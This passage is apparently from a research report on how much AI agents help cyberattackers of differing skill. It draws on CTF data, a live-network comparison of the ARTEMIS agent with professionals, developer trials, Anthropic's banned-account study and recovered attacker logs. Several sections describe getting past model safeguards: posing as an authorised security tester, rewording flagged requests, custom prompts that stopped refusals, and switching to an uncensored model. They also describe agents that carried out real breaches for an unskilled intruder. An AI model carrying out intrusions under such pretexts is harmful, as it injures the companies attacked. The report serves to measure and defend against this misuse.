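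In the company's next big contest, teams chose for themselves whether to use agents, and higher-ranked teams did so more often. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that in 2026 agent accounts appeared in 17 of the top 25 corporate teams, but in only 33 of the top 100. Agents earned 4.6 per cent of all the points. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* says that the people who brought agents were those who least needed help. A simple comparison of teams with and without agents would therefore credit the agents with some of their users' skill. Hack The Box itself says that the association doesn't prove the agents improved anyone's results.

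### Beginners on picoCTF

The picoCTF contest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab, attracts far more novices. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared its records from 2021 to 2026 in *Skill or Shortcut?* Between 20 and 26 per cent of active first-time entrants solved at least one hard challenge in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and nearly half did in 2026. The share solving three or more rose from 6 per cent in 2021 to nearly 25 per cent in 2026. Among American school teams, the share solving at least one hard challenge rose from about a fifth to a half in a single year.

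ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but first-time entrants in 2023 and 2024 did no better than those in 2021. If AI caused the jump, the early chat assistants weren't enough to produce it. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, report that players noticed a sudden improvement in AI around January and February 2026. They link it to agents that could take in a whole challenge, its source code and a long record of their own work at once. That fits the difference between RAND's trial and its retest a few months later.

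CyLab can't see whether a contestant is using AI, so the case that AI is the cause depends on ruling out other explanations. Kearns and colleagues say the challenges were as difficult as before. They also argue that leaked solutions would have caused a burst of late solves among weaker teams, whereas in 2026 teams solved the hard challenges within minutes of the start. Both arguments are reasonable, although the first relies on CyLab's own judgement of difficulty.

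Their third argument is weaker. They say that if the contest had attracted more talented people, everyone's performance would have risen, but returning players did worse. Of those who returned before AI tools were widely available, 84 per cent improved their ranking relative to the field, compared with 41 per cent of those who returned after 2023. But stronger newcomers would push returning players down such a ranking whether or not the newcomers used AI. The earlier group also all went from the 2021 contest to the 2022 one, which had an expanded track for beginners, and an influx of beginners would have made it easier for returning players to climb.

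So the fall from 84 to 41 per cent is poor evidence for the possibility, raised by Kearns and colleagues, that AI stops people learning. The rise among newcomers is better evidence of uplift, because it is large and sudden and appears among school teams as well as in the open contest. It is hard to see what else could have doubled beginners' success in a year. But the rise can't be used to calculate the size of the uplift, because nobody knows how many beginners used AI or how well they would have done without it.

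### Why a fast solve doesn't prove skill

At picoCTF, the median time for the first team to solve a hard challenge also fell, from about 40 minutes in 2024 and 2025 to five minutes in 2026. But this measures only the fastest team on each challenge, so one team with a good agent could lower the median even if every other team was as slow as before.

A fast solve doesn't show that the solver understood the challenge, either. Macaulay and colleagues built an agent that solved 20 challenges from a beginners' contest in under ten minutes, after the organisers had told them that AI wasn't much help. Anyone running that agent would have got the same flags. At picoCTF 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, and only their finishing times separated them. An experienced player argues in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. Xi and colleagues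 tried to deal with this by requiring a full record of each solution and giving no points for a correct flag without the work leading up to it.

A lack of understanding matters less for estimating uplift than for teaching, because an attacker who gets into a network has succeeded even if they can't explain how. But it does matter when the agent makes a mistake. Some picoCTF contestants let agents submit answers without checking them, and the agents picked up fake flags from websites that claimed to have the solutions. The contestants found out because the contest rejected the answers, which wouldn't happen in a real attack.

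Skill also matters for tasks an agent can't do. At Insomni'hack, a Swiss contest, the top team used AI and solved 27 of 30 challenges. According to Macaulay and colleagues, one of the three it didn't solve involved about eight gigabytes of data, too much for the AI tools to take in. Another was a video game on a physical console, and the third required contestants to trick the organisers in person.

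## What AI adds for working security experts

Researchers who recruit working security professionals instead of selecting contest winners can study what experts gain from an agent that already does many of the same tasks.

AI might let an expert do something they couldn't do before, finish the same attack sooner, or cover more targets. A study can easily miss some of these gains. For example, Meta's experts completed slightly fewer phases with Llama than without it, but they had only one target at a time, so the study didn't test whether Llama would help them cover more.

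### Professionals and agents on one live network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents look for flaws in the same live network, which belonged to a university's computer science department and had about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 for at least ten hours' work. Four had found critical flaws in software with 500,000 or more users.

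The researchers built their own agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate component tries to reproduce each flaw before reporting it. One version ran on GPT-5 and the other on a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The score combined the technical difficulty and seriousness of each finding. Only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's runs counted.

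| | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Median of the ten professionals | 6.5 | 100% | 59.0 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent (a simpler hacking agent), GPT-5 | 4 | 80% | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that used a mix of models came second overall. The winner had a head start from studying the network from outside before the researchers provided a machine to work on.

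Running autonomously on GPT-5, ARTEMIS scored 48.6 per cent on a standard set of CTFs and CyAgent scored 45.9 per cent. On the live network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much as CyAgent. An expert choosing between them on their CTF results would have had little reason to prefer either.

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as an average American penetration tester (someone paid to attack a client's systems to find their weaknesses). The abstract compares $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 is for the GPT-5 version, which finished in the middle of the field.

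Claude Code and another existing agent refused the task. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models but did not refuse, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its design and prompts. An expert who can build an agent may therefore get help that a model would refuse to give an ordinary user.

### What each side missed

Eight of the ten professionals found a web page that let anyone take control of certain Windows machines. ARTEMIS missed this because it struggled with graphical interfaces. It reported some minor faults in the same page and moved on. It also made mistakes that a person looking at a screen would not, such as mistaking a return to the login page for a successful login.

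Working from the command line sometimes helped ARTEMIS, though. Six professionals found a serious weakness in a modern server's management page, but none found the same weakness in an older server, because their browsers refused to load its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS found the weakness in the older server. ARTEMIS also followed up leads immediately, with up to eight agents working at once, whereas one of the best professionals noted a promising server and never went back to it.

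The researchers then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each of them at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that it could do the technical work but mainly struggled to recognise where to look. An expert partner might be able to give it similar hints, although the researchers already knew what the flaws were.

Nobody tested a professional working with ARTEMIS, but the published lists of findings allow a rough estimate of what the two could have found by pooling their results. Judging by the titles, at least six of the stronger version's nine valid findings were missing from the winner's 13. The next-best professional's list would have added about seven. In each case, the researchers rated four of the added flaws high or critical. Pooling results with the agent would therefore have helped the winner about as much as pooling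 them with the next-best professional.

This fits the earlier model in which an expert and an agent both try every step. But combining finished lists leaves out anything the expert could gain by steering the agent.

The comparison has other limits. The professionals weren't given an AI assistant, but their instructions didn't forbid one, so some of them may have used AI. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Ten hours is short for this kind of work, which usually takes one or two weeks. With more time, the professionals might have found many of the extra flaws that the agent found.

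### Specialists who directed agents

Some specialists have described how they divided their own work with agents, but none of these accounts includes a similar team doing the same job without AI.

For AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, staff spent two weeks looking for faults in a test copy of the institute's own research platform, assuming that the attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access. Having a coding agent read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious faults, but many of the reported faults were harmless or were deliberate design choices. The most experienced engineers spent so much time sorting through the reports that this method became the most labour-intensive.

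The staff also built an autonomous agent to probe the running system. Separately, a security researcher worked with a model, approving each of its actions and following the best leads by hand while the model kept searching. The agent found the same hidden fault as the researcher and model, so the researcher's steering evidently wasn't essential. The fault let an ordinary user reach other people's data through a chain of five steps.

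One model found this attack for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens. Neither figure includes two weeks of staff time. The nearest thing to a baseline is the opinion of AISI's engineers, who thought a routine review would probably have missed the fault. But a specialist who spent two weeks searching for such faults might have done better than a routine review.

The RSA factoring records have a slightly better baseline. RSA is a widely used encryption method that relies on very large numbers being hard to split into their two prime factors, and researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the 2020 record, for an 829-bit number, took about 2,700 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). The work ran on tens of thousands of machines over a few months.

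Eric Lu, of the software company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number in September 2026. kjfriedo explains in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* that Lu used the same algorithm and open-source program as the 2020 team but moved the heavy calculations to graphics processors (GPUs). Cognition's Devin agents helped to write and speed up the new code, tune its settings and organise the computation. The computing would have cost about $414,000 at market prices. Lu estimated that the most expensive stage was about ten times cheaper than with the best previously public methods.

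*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Stephen Weis, an Anthropic researcher, used Claude and idle GPUs to factor an 896-bit number sixteen days after RSA-260 was factored. In both projects, the person chose the problem and had access to many GPUs, and other people had already written the basic software.

We can't determine how much the agents contributed by comparing the result with the 2020 record, because the 2020 team had older hardware and no GPUs. We would need to estimate how long a skilled programmer would have taken to adapt the same software alone. Programming labour may have been the bottleneck, since the record stood for six years and was then broken twice in 16 days. But few people with the right skills have hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to spare, which could also explain the gap.

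The factoring records also show that the gains to experts overlap. Lu's agents helped mainly by reducing the resources needed for known work, but a large enough reduction can make a task feasible for the first time.

Agents may also help specialists find better attack methods. Google DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to forge signatures and factor keys with 1024-bit RSA, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026). That key size is old, and keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure. Experts who can already carry out every known attack may gain more from a better method than from faster routine work.

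### Trials of experienced programmers

The closest controlled evidence about experts comes from software development. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks on mature projects where they had worked for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

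METR (2026) reports that the tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. It also reports a follow-up that began in August 2025, by which time many developers were using agents. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time for the ten original developers who returned and 4 per cent less for 47 new developers. Both confidence intervals include a slowdown of up to 9 per cent.

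Those savings are probably underestimates, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. Leaving out the tasks on which AI saves the most time lowers the average saving.

The developers' pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made them choosier. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

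The trial also measured parallel work poorly. Some developers switched to another task while an agent was running, then found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The trial may therefore have missed gains from working on several tasks at once, which could matter a great deal to a hacker with many possible targets.

The first trial may understate how much AI would help experts with hacking. The developers in the trial knew their projects extremely well, while an attacker usually starts with an unfamiliar system. Developers also have to write code that others can maintain, but an attacker's code may need to work only once.

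Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides larger but less controlled evidence, from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise in the task's subject, which could be accounting or law as well as programming. Evidence such as passing tests confirmed success in 15 per cent of sessions with novices and 28 to 33 per cent of sessions with users of intermediate skill or above.

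Experts also got more out of each prompt, with Claude taking an average of 12 actions in response, compared with 5 for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else.

These figures are success rates with AI, not the gain from using it, so they don't show that experts gain the most from agents. For example, if AI raised novices' success rate from 1 to 15 per cent and experts' from 25 to 33 per cent, novices would gain 14 percentage points and experts only 8.

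The expertise ratings could also be partly circular. Claude considered whether the user corrected it or it corrected the user, so a session that went well for some other reason might have made the user look more expert. Anthropic compared similar kinds of task and user, but that can't remove this problem.

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate level. If that carries over to hacking, a competent system administrator might direct an agent nearly as well as a professional hacker. Specialists would still gain something from AI, but their advantage over other people who use it would shrink.

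### Why a strong agent may add little

Experts often succeed without AI. In the ARTEMIS study, every professional found at least one critical flaw that gave administrator-level access, so AI could not have raised the share who did. But the target was a large university network with many neglected machines. On a better-defended network, where some professionals would fail, an agent could raise that share.

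Professionals also have good tools, and all ten began with automated scans. The simpler agents mostly reported the kinds of flaw that such scans detect, so they would have added little to a professional's own results. This is less true of better agents, since ARTEMIS found more complex flaws.

Much of an expert's time may go on work that the agent doesn't speed up. In Anthropic's data, people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Anthropic's engineers also used Claude to rewrite an important piece of the company's software in another programming language. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026) reports that a week of AI coding led to months of verification, so faster coding would barely have shortened the project. Similarly, an attack that includes seven days of work without AI help must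 take at least a week.

Checking AI output is a burden in security work too, as AISI's engineers found with the source-code reports, and it can be worse in research. In *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*, a cryptographer writes that models are obviously improving and have given surprising answers to questions that are several years old. But an apparent new result may not be real, and only someone with the right expertise can tell.

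How much checking an expert must do depends on the task. Anyone can check a proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, which made the RSA projects well suited to AI. An attacker can often check a suspected flaw by trying it, at least when a failed attempt won't alert the defenders, and doesn't need the months of testing that a company's main software requires.

### How experts could still gain the most

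The case for large expert uplift is mostly that AI could save experts time. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations are safe only because skilled attackers are scarce. A company with 50 employees may have weak defences, but the attackers who could easily break in have more valuable targets. If AI makes their slowest steps much faster, they can attack the small company as well. They don't need an agent that can complete the whole attack, because they can direct the attack themselves.

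Irregular gives little data on how much time or money an attacker would save, but its earlier post, *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, shows that agents became able to do more of the difficult work. The best models' success rate on its hardest private tasks rose from near zero in mid-2025 to roughly 60 per cent by late autumn. These tasks involve finding and exploiting flaws at a level that normally requires an advanced or expert researcher.

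At that time, Irregular found the models good at individual technical actions but poor at planning a long attack or abandoning a failed approach. An expert could supply those skills, which fits with ARTEMIS doing better when it received hints. The Zero Energy results a year later suggest that agents now need less of this help. Experts can therefore hand over longer stretches of work, but their judgement may add less to each attack.

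Checking reports still limits how many agents one person can supervise, though the limit may be fairly high. Suppose an expert takes 20 minutes to check each report from an agent as accurate as the stronger version of ARTEMIS. In ten hours, the expert could check 30 reports, about 25 of them valid. The median professional in the study found 6.5 valid flaws in a similar time. Producing the 30 reports would take about 27 hours of agent running time and cost about $1,600, but several agents could run at once on different networks.

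This calculation assumes that the agents keep finding flaws at the same rate and that the reports are equally easy to check. It also counts flaws instead of completed attacks, and finding 25 ways into other networks doesn't help an attacker who wants one particular secret.

New exploits could matter more against a single well-defended target, where even an expert may have almost no chance of success without AI. DeepMind's RSA work and Irregular's discovery of unknown flaws with GPT-6 Astra are the best evidence that agents can contribute here. An expert is also better able than a novice to recognise a valuable flaw and use it without being noticed. But neither project compared its results with those of unaided specialists, so the size of this gain is unknown.

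A fairly simple extension of the ARTEMIS study could measure what AI adds for experts. Researchers would randomly assign professionals to work with or without a current agent, run the agent alone on the same network, and record the flaws found and the time spent on checking. They might need to do this soon, because METR's experience suggests that experts will become less willing to work without AI. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and a return to tasks that the researchers choose. Both changes would suit penetration testers, who are used to working on a fixed target for a fee.

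## What recorded attacks show about the attacker's skill

Records of real attacks cover people researchers can't recruit for trials and networks that weren't built for testing. AI companies can read their users' requests, and careless attackers sometimes leave whole conversations with an agent on a machine they have broken into. Researchers have used both kinds of record to work out how skilled the attackers were and what AI did for them.

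### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

The largest study, Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques, and leaves out accounts with too little detail to match.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which measures how worrying its use of Claude was. The score is the sum of ratings for the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Someone who built working malware can therefore get a high score without ever using it, so a high score doesn't mean that an attack succeeded.

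The attackers' skill made surprisingly little difference to how many techniques they used. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The rating of technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation.

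But the study counts only the techniques that people used Claude for. A skilled attacker may carry out several others without AI, so the real gap in ability could be wider than the counts of 16 and 20 suggest. Two people can also get help with the same technique and do it very differently. The figures show that unskilled people now attempt a wide range of techniques, but not that they do them well.

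The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. People asked for more help with work inside networks they had already entered and less with getting in. For example, the use of Claude to find accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9 per cent, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6 per cent.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. The rise also looks larger because it counts accounts that crossed a threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations would produce it, so many accounts may have moved only slightly. The score also includes the model's contribution, so a better model could raise it even if the attackers stayed the same. That would be a real effect of AI, but the score can't be converted into a number of extra break-ins.

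### How attackers organise the model's work

If skill and the number of techniques no longer identify the most dangerous attackers, defenders could look instead at the stage of the attack at which people use AI. Only 54 of the 832 used Claude for lateral movement (going from one machine to another inside a network), and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Some of that difference may come from the scoring method, which gives such techniques the most weight. Anthropic also expects this sign to become less useful as more attackers use AI inside networks.

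It predicts that the scaffold will be a more lasting difference. An attacker with a good scaffold can have the model scan a network, break in, collect passwords and copy data in one continuous operation, while a person makes only a few decisions. The main evidence is the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The campaign got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, although several low-risk accounts had used more.

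This is plausible, and it fits ARTEMIS's large lead over a simpler agent running the same model, but one campaign can't establish a general rule. ATT&CK has no entries for this kind of organisation, so the researchers couldn't count it across the 832 accounts as they did everything else. Having an agent clearly wasn't enough by itself, since the 80 per cent of accounts that had misused Claude Code scored no higher than those that used only the chat window.

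Attackers don't need the skill to build a scaffold if they can use someone else's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that free hacking frameworks now provide much of what the espionage group had built for itself. An attacker's scaffold may therefore soon be no better a sign of skill than the number of techniques they use.

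### The attacker who breached 14 companies

A case made public in June 2026 shows in more detail how one apparently unskilled person worked. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes an intruder who ran AI agents on a hacked server. The server's owner discovered this and copied the intruder's files before cleaning the machine. The files held more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the prompts and the models' reasoning. Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, did nearly all of the hacking, and OpenAI's Codex did a little.

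According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, the attacker typed vague instructions such as "recon this", and the agent then researched the target's exposed services, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected data. After each break-in, it wrote a report estimating what the data was worth.

Safeguards hardly slowed him down. He said the work was an authorised security test, and in all those sessions Claude flagged a policy violation nine times and Codex once. When that happened, he usually reworded the request. Most blocks came when he asked how to make money from stolen data, which is harder to pass off as a security test.

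He made basic mistakes in protecting himself. He ran the agents on someone else's server, where the owner could find the logs. He asked Claude to edit his résumé, which contained his full name, and later confirmed his home internet address to Claude.

The amateur hacker got into at least 14 companies and took data, but may have earned nothing. BGR's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* reports that he tried to steal about $4 million in cryptocurrency. The logs contain no confirmation that he stole any money, and OALABS found no evidence that he sold the data or used it for extortion, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*. Unlike the novice in the five-step model, he seems to have had trouble making money after an agent took over the technical steps.

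The case supports the inference from RAND's retest that a person with little skill can get results by delegating to an agent. It goes further than the retest because the targets were real companies that hadn't been set up for him to break into. But calculating his success rate would require knowing how many companies he attacked unsuccessfully, in addition to the 14 he broke into.

He may also have been more experienced than his prompts suggest. He had several stolen copies of Claude in his files, so he apparently made a habit of taking over other people's AI agents. Vague prompts are also a poor guide to skill. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for several large data thefts, also gave Claude general goals and left the details to it. Some of the best teams in the William & Mary student contest did much the same.

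### Logs that suggest skill still matters

Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, from August 2026, draws on prompt logs and other files that attackers had left behind. It concludes instead that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices produced tools that technically worked but did little and were hard to improve. Skilled attackers built effective platforms for breaking into systems, or steadily found previously unknown flaws.

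One person with little understanding of programming got a model to write software that knocks websites offline by flooding them with traffic. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions that could send the traffic. But he couldn't repair the software himself, and the model began to resist his requests once it detected what he was doing, so every fix took more persuasion.

Another attacker knew a great deal about bulk email but not much about programming. He used AI to build and run a system for testing tens of millions of addresses, and often told it little more than to do everything. He supplied some of the design and noticed when the delivery figures made no sense. The AI spent a substantial share of the sessions fixing faults it had introduced, and one fault, in the digital signatures that show mail is genuine, remained throughout the recorded period.

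This person would be hard to place on a single scale from novice to expert, because AI gave him a skill he lacked and he caught some of its mistakes using one he already had. A complete beginner with the same agent might have believed the figures.

Cisco Talos and Anthropic's study disagree less than they seem to. Talos judged how well the finished tools worked, while Guru and colleagues rated how worrying people's use of Claude was. Unskilled people could easily ask for the same things as skilled people and get worse results. However, Talos based its judgement on individual cases and gives no count of how many novices succeeded or failed.

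### More attacks, but not better ones

Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the security company Proofpoint, told a conference in Dublin in November 2026 that claims about AI making attackers better were "marketing nonsense". Coker (2026) reports her examples in *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks*. Proofpoint often finds AI-written malware that doesn't work. In one case, attackers used AI to write code for exploiting a chain of browser flaws, but it often misbehaved and was easy to detect.

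Her most useful example is a criminal group that Proofpoint calls TA4903, because it shows the same attackers before and after they adopted AI. The group used to send convincing emails that impersonated American government bodies. Since it began using AI, the text of its emails often hasn't matched the subject line or the attachment, and some emails have been blank. Its fake websites have also started to look alike.

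Worse emails don't necessarily mean fewer victims. If each message is half as likely to fool someone but the group sends five times as many, it will fool 2.5 times as many people. Larson accepts that AI has made campaigns faster and larger, but argues that this doesn't make them more sophisticated.

The NCSC reached a similar view two weeks later, when it reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that used old flaws and ordinary tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that, compared with human attackers, the agents search more thoroughly and learn from failures immediately. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be stealthier.

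These findings are compatible. In the following invented example, AI triples the number of attacks by 100 experienced attackers and brings in 1,000 newcomers, who rarely succeed.

| Attackers | Attacks per month | Success rate | Break-ins per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 experienced attackers, before AI | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
| The same 100, with AI | 3,000 | 20% | 600 |
| 1,000 newcomers, with AI | 10,000 | 2% | 200 |

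Break-ins rise from 200 to 800 a month, as the NCSC might expect. The average attack gets worse, with the overall success rate falling from 20 to about 6 per cent, so someone in Larson's position sees a lot of poor work. Some unskilled people break into real companies, but the best attackers can't break into harder targets than before.

The example also shows why it is hard to say which group gains more. The newcomers go from no break-ins to 200, but the experienced attackers account for 400 of the 600 extra break-ins. A novice can also become able to carry out much harder attacks without any change in the hardest attack that anyone can carry out.

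### Whether the ceiling is still fixed

Some of the operations in Anthropic's September report suggest that AI is letting people do harder work. One group of Chinese-speaking operators included two undergraduates from a school of computer and communication engineering. The group's agents found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. Another of the group's automated searches found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month.

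Those students were closer to what this report calls technical participants than to novices. One had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Specialists could find such flaws before AI, and the students might have found a few without it. But they found so many so quickly that AI seems to have done more than speed up routine work.

A French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics and got into at least 14. He used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and the attack worked on at least four sites. He also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search engine for exposing people affiliated with a political movement.

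Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The activist's campaign is probably the best evidence for this, although a person who could direct it for a month may have had considerable skill. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so their success rate of one in three may not be typical. Even in these cases, it says, the attacks were of familiar kinds and none depended on an entirely new technique, but one person could now carry them out more cheaply and quickly.

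Past attacks are also a poor guide to the most that newer models can do. None of the hacking operations in the September report used Anthropic's most capable models, and the attacker who breached 14 companies used models at least a generation behind the best. The NCSC had found nothing new in the autumn's attacks. A week later, it called the Zero Energy result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

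### Who gets into the records

Attackers appear in these records only if somebody notices them, which can make skill seem less important than it is. Suppose 1,000 unskilled people and 100 skilled people try to use AI for hacking, and 5 per cent of the unskilled and 50 per cent of the skilled do something serious enough to get banned. A study of banned accounts would then contain 50 people from each group, and skill would seem to make no difference, even though the skilled people were ten times as likely to do something that serious.

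Each kind of record misses some attackers. Anthropic can't see people who run open models on their own computers. Recovered logs come from attackers careless enough to leave them behind, so they probably make AI users look less competent than they are. Larson's examples have a similar problem, because AI use is easy to spot in a blank email or a nonsensical code comment, but a good AI-written email may look like any other.

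Counts of published cases also depend on how much attention such cases get. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks with known or suspected AI use between January 2023 and 17 November 2026. AI carried out at least part of the attack work in 13 of the 80 attacks from 2025 (16 per cent) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45 per cent). This rise fits the spread of agents, but security companies have also become more interested in such cases. Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers.

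Researchers also have to infer an attacker's skill from activity that AI has changed. They may credit the attacker with the model's ability when they see good code, or mistake an expert in a hurry for a beginner when they see lazy prompts.

### The missing comparison

The most serious gap is that nobody knows what the same attackers would have done without AI. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It can observe the harm caused with AI, but has to estimate how much would have happened without it.

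How many of the 14 company breaches AI was responsible for depends on how many the attacker could have carried out with free scanning tools and published attack code. If he could have carried out none, AI was responsible for all 14. If he could have carried out ten, it was responsible for four, though it may also have saved him weeks of work. His prompts suggest that the number is closer to none, but he wrote them knowing that the agent would fill in the details, so they may understate his skill.

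Comparing attackers with their own past, as Larson did with TA4903, is better than having no baseline, but it can still mislead. The group may have lost its best writer in the same year, or decided that volume mattered more than quality.

AI companies and security firms could use account bans as a rough experiment. If they shared their data, they could check whether an attacker's break-ins became rarer or slower after a ban, compared with those of similar attackers who kept their accounts. The comparison would probably understate what AI adds, because a banned attacker can open another account or change models. Cisco Talos watched one attacker abandon a model that wouldn't help and finish the task with an uncensored one.

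## Estimating uplift from test scores, and the thresholds in safety policies

Analysts can estimate uplift from an AI's test scores even without a trial or knowledge of what real attackers would have done unaided. They ask experts how much an AI that can do certain test tasks would help a certain kind of attacker, then put the answers into a model of the attack. AI companies face a similar problem when they apply their safety policies, because they have to judge how dangerous an AI is before releasing it.

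### From a test score to an estimate of harm

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attack scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. They range in sophistication from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to a leading state's hackers stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer. Others cover ransomware, where criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment, and sabotage of electricity networks.

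Every model has the same basic form:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The researchers split an attack into steps from the ATT&CK catalogue and multiply the steps' chances of success to get the overall chance, as in the five-step model. Each chance is conditional on the attacker having completed the previous step, so the steps don't have to be independent. They first estimate every number for a baseline with little or no AI, using reports from police, government agencies and security companies.

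They then bring in AI through two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench consists of CTFs, and BountyBench consists of real software flaws that companies had paid rewards for. Experts see individual tasks, not an overall score. For each task, they assume attackers have an AI that can do that task and any easier one, and estimate how the numbers in the model would change.

Somebody therefore has to convert a score into a level of difficulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of 37 Cybench tasks, or about 20. Murray and colleagues assumed that these were the 20 easiest of the full 42. The hardest of those 20 had taken the fastest human team 45 minutes.

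The conversion for BountyBench was cruder. An OpenAI agent had found five of the 47 flaws, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. They added up these ranks and treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder, though it had found only two of those 14 and three much harder ones. The conversion therefore understates how much this agent would help an attacker who needs one of those harder flaws, and may overstate its help to one who needs an easy flaw.

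Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each number, discussed their reasons in an online workshop, and then estimated again. This method, called a Delphi study, takes weeks or months, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers simulated the experts by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security specialists. One human expert checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

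Finally, a computer picks a random value from an expert's range for each number and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible harm.

### Ransomware attacks on small companies

In the ransomware scenario, ten criminal groups of about ten people each break into companies with revenues of $10 million to $50 million by exploiting flaws in internet-facing software. They then copy the companies' data and encrypt their files. The simulated experts also worked through this scenario, so their estimates can be compared with the baseline.

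| | Little or no AI | AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance of getting in | 60% | 66% |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% | 61% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% |
| Chance of reaching other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Chance of encrypting the files | 80% | 82% |
| Four other steps combined | 59% | 59% |
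| Chance of completing the whole attack | 6.4% | about 10% |
| Average harm per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Expected harm per year | $102 million | about $240 million |

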